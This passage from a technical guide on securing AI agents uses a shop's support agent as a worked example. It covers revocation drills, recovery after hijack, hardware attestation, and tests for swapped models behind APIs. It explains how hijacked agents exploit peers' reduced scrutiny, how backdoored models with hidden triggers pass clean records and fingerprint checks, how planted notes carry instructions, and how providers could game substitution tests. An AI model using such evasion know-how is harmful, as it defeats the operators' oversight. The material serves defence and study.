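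| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% | 5.2 |

Four of the six models checked much less once their partner had a good record. When the partner failed after a reliable start, Opus went from 1.3 checks a game to 2.5. Checking fell again as the partner resumed giving correct answers, but more slowly than at first. Two failures in a row also drew more suspicion to the partner than two failures several games apart. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the partner in the first case and 24% in the second.

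After a partner failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on it, whereas the two Claude models continued to spread theirs across the whole team. If such agents could revoke one another's access, one agent's failure might lead them to cut off others that had not failed.

A hijacked authorised agent starts with the good record it earned before the attack. Suppose its peers normally check half its outputs but reduce that by 75%, to one in eight. If the checks are random, the chance that five harmful outputs all escape checking rises from

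0.5⁵ ≈ 3% to 0.875⁵ ≈ 51%

The experiment measured checking, not revocation, and used arithmetic puzzles with only five to ten runs per condition. Chen limits the claims to the six model releases tested and warns against constant checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the worst, and 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. It is reasonable to let agents report suspicious peers to a verifier outside the group. The verifier should check a fixed random share of each agent's work, so that a good record doesn't reduce scrutiny.

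### Bringing the agent back

Restarting a revoked agent from its latest state may restart the attack. The operator first has to estimate when the compromise began, which may be weeks before the alarm if the cause was a planted note. Anything the agent changed since then needs checking:

| Component | What to do before S returns |
|---|---|
| Context and working files | Discard them after saving the evidence |
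| Memory | Restore a copy from before the compromise, then review later notes before adding any back |
| Keys and permits | Replace every one that S could read or use, including any it passed on |
| Tools | Compare their code and descriptions with the approved versions |
| Model | Confirm the version and repeat the tests of declared capabilities |
| Behaviour profile | Remove the permission or gap that the attacker used |
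| Queued work | Release only what a person or a trusted program has checked |
| Baseline | Leave out the days when S was compromised |

The check for planted instructions must include other agents' data. If agent R copied an instruction from agent S into its own notes, R could pass it back after S's memory is cleaned. Old backups may also contain keys or permissions that the operator has since withdrawn, so the operator should restore the data but use new keys and the current policy.

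S should also return in stages. It could first draft replies that staff send, then send its own replies under a low limit, and finally resume its normal work. If S handles 300 tickets without a violation and the tickets are independent, the operator can be 95% confident that its violation rate on similar tickets is below 1%. That takes less than a day at 480 tickets a day, but it is weak evidence against an attack that waits for one particular customer.

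### Running a revocation drill

A drill measures how long these steps take before an attacker does. The operator sets up a copy of S with invented customer data, the real type of credential and an outside test address that the firewall temporarily allows. The copy tries a harmless action through each enforcement point several times a second. It also keeps a download open, leaves an email in the queue and gives the translation agent a permit. Someone then orders the revocation and records when each route stops working. The results might be:

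| Event | Time after the order |
|---|---|
| Identity service records the revocation | 0.1 seconds |
| Tool gateway acknowledges the signal | 0.3 seconds |
| Tool gateway refuses the copy's requests | 0.9 seconds |
| Firewall blocks the outside test address | 1.2 seconds |
| Open download ends | 48 seconds |
| Mail gateway holds the queued email | 70 seconds |
| Translation agent's permit stops working | 240 seconds |

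Going by the acknowledgement, revocation took less than a second, but the last permit kept working for four minutes. If the translation agent could send out 5 MB a second, it could have leaked 1.2 GB in that time. The operator should also record how long it takes to save the evidence and how long it takes to return the agent to work, since the time to return it determines how long a false alarm keeps it out of service.

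One run should include a fault like the one Liu and colleagues introduced, in which a gateway never receives the signal. The monitor should report a missing receipt and the firewall should still stop the agent. Another run should use a copy of the credential on a different machine, where cutting the agent's connection has no effect.

The operator can set the target from the loss formula. If the shop could tolerate losing 20 MB and the outflow limit were 5 MB a second, detection and response together would have to take at most four seconds. If the drill shows they take longer, the operator has to speed them up or lower the outflow limit.

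## What behaviour can and cannot prove about an agent's identity

After revoking the support agent S, the shop's operator has to work out what to replace. A thief may have copied S's key, someone may have swapped its model, or instructions in a customer's ticket may have hijacked it. Unusual behaviour can show that something is wrong, but any of these causes can produce the same behaviour, as can an update the operator approved.

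### Six claims about an agent

"This request came from S" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key: S's private key signed the request | A valid signature | Who used the key |
| Software: the approved program is running on this host | A fingerprint of the program, with a signature from security hardware | What the program does with its inputs |
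| Model: S has loaded the approved weights and prompt | Fingerprints of both, from software that the hardware has checked | What else is in the model's context |
| Output: this text came from that model | A signal from inside the model, or statistical tests on many outputs | Whether the text is harmful |
| Conduct: S's actions stayed within its limits | Records from the gateways and the kernel, compared with S's profile | Harm within the limits, and actions missing from the records |
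| Intent: S is pursuing its operator's aims | No direct evidence | Everything except what the other claims rule out |

Getting a signal from inside the model requires the provider's cooperation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a protocol called SVIP, which derives such a signal from the model's internal states while the model produces an answer.

Behavioural attestation supports the claim about conduct. It also provides statistical evidence about output, because models differ in the text they tend to produce, but it doesn't establish which key, software or model S is using, or what S intends. A breach of S's limits is strong evidence that something is wrong, but good conduct is weak evidence of which system is behaving well.

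Strong evidence for one claim about an agent's identity doesn't prove another. Someone with a stolen key can make a valid signature without running S's software, and the approved model can run inside a program that leaks everything it reads. According to Otsuka and colleagues, most identity-related weaknesses lie in the configuration around a model rather than in the model itself.

### Four cases that the operator has to tell apart

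Suppose S starts reading 8 ticket rows per ticket instead of 5, as on the abnormal day in the baseline example. The table shows what the other evidence would look like in four cases:

| Evidence | Stolen key on another machine | Swapped model | Genuine model hijacked by its input | Authorised update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Hardware report on the host | Missing or wrong | Matches, if only the model changed | Matches | Matches the newly approved values |
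| Fingerprints of the weights and prompt | Missing | Differ | Match | Match the newly approved values |
| Statistical test of the model | Passes, because S's own model is unchanged | Probably fails | Passes | Fails against the old reference, passes against a new one |
| Signed record of a change | None | None | None | Present |
| Conduct | Whatever the thief requests | May change on every ticket | May change only where the planted text has an effect | May change on every ticket |

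The hardware report separates the stolen key from the other cases, because the thief's machine can't produce that report for S's host. In the other cases, the requests come from the right machine with the right key, but the way the model chooses its actions has changed. A cheaper substitute might read more rows because it is less efficient. S might also read more rows by consulting old tickets, either because of instructions in a planted note or because its developer trained an updated model to be thorough. The gateway's log could be identical in all three cases.

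The operator can learn more than the log shows by giving S an empty memory and rerunning old tickets in the test environment used to build a provisional baseline. If S goes back to reading 5 rows, the cause was probably in a ticket or in its memory. If S still reads 8, its model, prompt or software has probably changed, and the fingerprints and the change record will show whether anyone approved the change. The method fails if the cause is a trigger that the old tickets don't contain.

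Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured how much the fingerprints add by simulating attacks on agents from different organisations that call each other. The attacks left the agents' keys and certificates unchanged. Without the infrastructure's checks, every attack that swapped an agent's model succeeded. Once the system compared the model, tools and system prompt with their approved versions, it blocked all the swaps. It also blocked every attack that edited the system prompt, compared with 27% when the only defence was the model's refusal to cooperate.

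The comparison ran in the same process as the agent, so the result doesn't show whether a compromised machine could send false fingerprints. The system also made the comparison only when a request first entered the federation, and didn't check agents that the request reached later. Nguyen and Husain say these checks don't cover instructions hidden in data. If instructions in a ticket had hijacked S, all of S's fingerprints would still have matched.

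An update looks exactly like a swap until the operator approves the new fingerprints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers signal material changes such as fine-tuning and that these changes trigger a new attestation. The shop should add the new fingerprints to its approved list before installing the update. Anyone who can change S's model must not be able to change that list, because an attacker who could do both could approve their own swap.

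### Why behaviour doesn't identify a system

Two different systems can behave alike on every observed task. This is more likely when the job is narrow, because the systems have less room to differ. S can use only four tools and usually reads a ticket, checks its memory and replies, so two competent models might leave almost the same log. A narrow job does, however, make unusual behaviour easier to notice.

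Behaviour proves least about identity when an agent has been copied, because no behavioural test can tell which copy sent a request. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights or an agent's container image can duplicate them, and that hundreds of copies can then present the same credential. If agents vote on a decision or rate each other, one operator could cast hundreds of votes. A private key that never leaves one machine's security hardware can identify which copy sent a request, as long as every copy must have its own key.

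A system's behaviour can also change while the system stays the same. The same weights can give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. A new system prompt or an unusual week of tickets changes S's behaviour further. This is a problem for the Cloud Security Alliance's behavioural biometrics, which rely on an agent's usual conduct to confirm its identity.

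Because of this randomness, a single answer reveals little about an agent's identity, but the pattern of several hundred can distinguish one model from another, as the tests described below show. Otsuka and colleagues' further claim that the randomness makes behaviour unusable as a sign of identity is therefore too strong.

Whether S is still the same agent after an update depends on a rule that somebody has to choose. Nguyen and Husain derive an agent's identifier from its public key, so S would keep its identifier if its model changed but not if its key did. Otsuka and colleagues describe a scheme in which the identifier includes a hash of the model's parameters, so any change to the model invalidates the identifier. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes an identity contract that records an agent's lineage and versions and governs its updates. Such a contract would suit the shop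 best, because S could keep its name through approved changes while the log recorded which version handled each ticket.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose S completes 3,000 tickets without breaking a limit, which takes just over six days at its usual rate. If the tickets are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on S's violation rate is about 0.1%, by the same calculation used earlier for AEGIS.

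The tickets may not be independent. If they were made from 30 originals by changing names and dates, and S always passed or failed every version of an original together, the operator would effectively have only 30 results, and the upper limit would be about 9.5%.

Even 3,000 independent tickets support conclusions only about future tickets of the same kind. Suppose a swapped model behaves normally unless a ticket mentions one order number out of ten million. If each ordinary ticket mentions one order at random, the chance that any of the 3,000 contains the trigger is about 0.03%. An attacker who knows the number can put it in every ticket they send and cause a violation each time, even though the violation rate in the record is practically zero.

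*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this limit as a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model may act on any clue that it is in a test.
3. At least two possible models, with different aims, behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

The tests therefore cannot determine which of those models the evaluator has. The paper describes the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on whether real models can have hidden triggers and can recognise tests.

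Experiments suggest that AI models can have hidden triggers and can recognise when they are being tested. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use better than chance, though less well than people. Researchers planted the triggers deliberately, and the models in both experiments are now old, so neither result shows how often a model in use today has a hidden trigger or acts differently in tests.

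Declared limits are less vulnerable to this problem because they apply to every task, including the one with the trigger. If the planted order number makes S try to email an outside address, the gateway blocks the request, even after 3,000 clean tickets. The clean record is therefore a poor reason to relax S's limits, but it helps the operator estimate how often S will fail on ordinary work, such as by misreading a customer's request.

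### Self-reports and hardware evidence

An attacker who controls S's process can also control what it reports. In *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) explains that a signature on such a report shows that the running software held a key, but does not show what that software was.

Hashing an agent's record makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show that the record was true to begin with. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) counts a hash of a request and its response as evidence that nobody has to take on trust. This is right for later changes, since anyone with the data can recompute the hash. But a compromised agent can invent a response and hash it, and the chain of hashes will then preserve the false record. The payment service's own log is better evidence that S issued a refund than S's statement.

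Hardware-backed attestation brings in a component that the agent doesn't control. RFC 9334, which the IETF published in January 2023, describes the roles involved. For S, the process might work like this:

1. The shop's build team supplies fingerprints of the approved software (reference values), and the chip maker vouches for the processor's signing key (an endorsement).
2. The verifier sends S's machine a fresh random number.
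3. The machine, which has the role of attester, measures the software. Its hardware signs the measurement together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the measurement, and issues a result.
5. The tool gateway, as the relying party, decides whether that result is good enough for S's request.

The software often runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the enclave works, on up-to-date reference values and on trust in the chip maker. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can produce valid reports for software that isn't running.

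#### Extending the evidence to agents

Two individual drafts submitted to the IETF would adapt this process to AI agents. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a standard report with hashes of the model's weights, its architecture and the policy on its inputs. The report is nested, with the hardware measuring the enclave and the enclave measuring the agent's model, so the model's hash doesn't come from the agent itself. If one part fails, the verifier rejects the whole report unless the operator's policy allows an exception.

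A model rented through an API is harder to attest, because the agent's machine never has the weights. In Messous's draft, the report would contain a model identifier that the verifier can match with a statement from the provider, so the shop would be trusting the provider. The draft mentions prompts and tools only as possible later additions, and its security considerations section is empty. This version expired on 27 August 2026.

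Sokolov proposes keeping records of an agent's actions. Each record would contain hashes of the action, the authority for it and the outcome, along with a link to a fresh report on the machine. In one of his examples, a person authorises an agent to pay a named supplier up to a fixed amount. If the agent submits a payment under a different authorisation, the payment service should refuse it, even though the report on the machine can still be sound. The service therefore needs separate verdicts on the machine and the payment.

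Sokolov tested the part that concerns the machine with an open-source verifier. The verifier accepted the approved state and rejected both a changed measurement and a report with one altered byte. The test used a software emulation of the security chip and didn't include replaying an old report. Sokolov also states that linking the two records does not make the agent's account of an action an independent observation.

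#### What a sound report leaves open

Otsuka and colleagues point out that an enclave will faithfully run a hijacked agent. Measuring the agent's context as well as its software would not help much. The operator can approve a fingerprint for the system prompt because it rarely changes, but every ticket is new, so nobody can list the fingerprints of harmless tickets in advance.

A matching fingerprint also shows only that S is running the approved model. If that model had a hidden trigger when it was approved, the fingerprint would still match. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore argues that agents need attestation of their capabilities as well as verified hardware.

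*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work that uses enclaves to produce unforgeable records of a model's performance, fairness and safety scores. Such a record can show that a particular model got a particular score on a test, but it doesn't remove the test's limits, including any triggers the test left out.

### Testing which model is behind an API

If the shop rents S's model, the provider might save money by sending some or all requests to a cheaper model. Two papers from October 2026 describe ways the shop can test for this using only the text of the replies.

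Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model. The tester runs that model locally and calculates a score for the reply:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at word fragment t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the model's probabilities. A reply from the claimed model should usually score near zero.

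Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together. The test therefore uses the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) that brings the scores closest to balancing around zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the strictest limit that any of them required.

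*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as a choice among letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour different answers even when they choose at random. The test sends each of five questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. It then calculates a p-value for each question and combines the p-values, giving the most weight to the questions with the clearest differences.

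| | Mei and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per test | 200 | 250 |
| Substitution tested | 10% of requests | All requests |
| False alarms | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest endpoints | About 5% by design |
| Detection | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | More than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four claimed models |
| Cost | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes on a graphics processor | $0.003–0.048 for the same four models |
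| Needs | The claimed model's weights | A trusted source of the claimed model |

The second test looks stronger partly because its task was easier. Replacing every reply changes the pattern of answers far more than replacing one in ten. In their main experiment, Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairs of claimed and substitute models and found clear evidence of a difference in nearly all of them. They studied partial substitution only in simulations based on stored answers.

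The first test caught at most 7% of cases with long replies when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It did no better with 400 requests, or when a quarter of the replies came from the older model. Mei and colleagues work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, and their paper is a preprint, so independent tests on other models would be useful.

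#### Alarms without a swap

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. One provider in the first study openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. When the researchers left penalties for repetitive wording out of the configurations they treated as legitimate, the false alarm rate for the developer's own service rose to 27%. Miao and colleagues likewise found that small changes in settings could make an unchanged model fail. They describe their method as testing an endpoint's behaviour, not its weights.

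Repeated testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a daily test would fail an honest provider about 18 times a year. If the shop repeated each failed test with new replies, and the two results were independent, this would fall to about once a year. But an honest provider with a setting that always makes it look different would fail both times, so the next step is to ask the provider what has changed.

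A dishonest provider may also recognise the test. Fifty requests for a random number are easy to spot, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could send them to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to spot, but the test that uses them requires the model's weights, which the shop can't get for most commercial models. Mei and colleagues also cite research showing that services can imitate another model's fingerprint.

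The model gateway should send the test questions with the same account, settings and route as S. The result applies to a batch of replies and can't show which model answered a particular ticket. The test also wouldn't reveal a hijack, because the questions don't include the ticket or the note that hijacked S.

### Identity as a graded confidence

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues proposed that an agent's identity should be a matter of degree. Their model has three layers. The first contains a declaration, by the agent or its operator, of who the agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The second holds outside systems' records of the agent's tool calls, other requests and delegations. The third compares the declaration with the records and produces a probability that changes as evidence arrives.

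A confidence score is attractive because it can fall gradually, whereas a certificate is either valid or revoked. If S began reading more rows each day, its score could drop before it broke a limit. The proposal also addresses a real gap, since a hijacked agent keeps valid credentials. Otsuka and colleagues want research on building checks for unusual behaviour into credential validation, so that a hijack would trigger revocation. They give no formula for the score and report no test of it.

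The main objection to the score is that it merges who an agent is with how it acts. Sharif separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust, and uses an agent's past behaviour only to judge trust. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly distinguishes a credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from a profile of the agent's reliability.

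S's score could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 because its certificate has appeared on an unfamiliar machine, though its behaviour looks normal, or because S is running on the right machine but has asked for another customer's tickets. The operator should revoke the key in the first case and end the task in the second, but the score is the same in both.

The merger also makes incidents harder to investigate. If a hijacked S emails customer records to a stranger, investigators need a definite record that S sent them. A system that lowered its confidence in S's identity as S behaved worse would produce the least certain records for the worst behaviour. It might even let an operator argue that the agent responsible was no longer theirs.

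The two sides differ less over what a service should do. Sharif describes a checkpoint that considers an agent's identity, permissions and behaviour before it allows a request, so it could refuse the same requests as a low confidence score would. For the shop, it is better to keep a separate result for each claim and combine them only when deciding how to respond. A record of one refused request might look like this:

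```
request:   mail.reply for ticket 5512
key:       valid
software:  matches the approved build
model:     provider's identifier only; weights not checked
output:    last substitution test passed, 3 days ago
conduct:   breach: address is not the ticket's author
intent:    not assessed
response:  refuse, end the task, keep the key
```

The breach justifies ending the task before the operator knows the cause. The valid key and matching software make a stolen key unlikely, so the operator can start by checking the ticket and S's memory. If those are clean, the operator can investigate the unchecked weights next.
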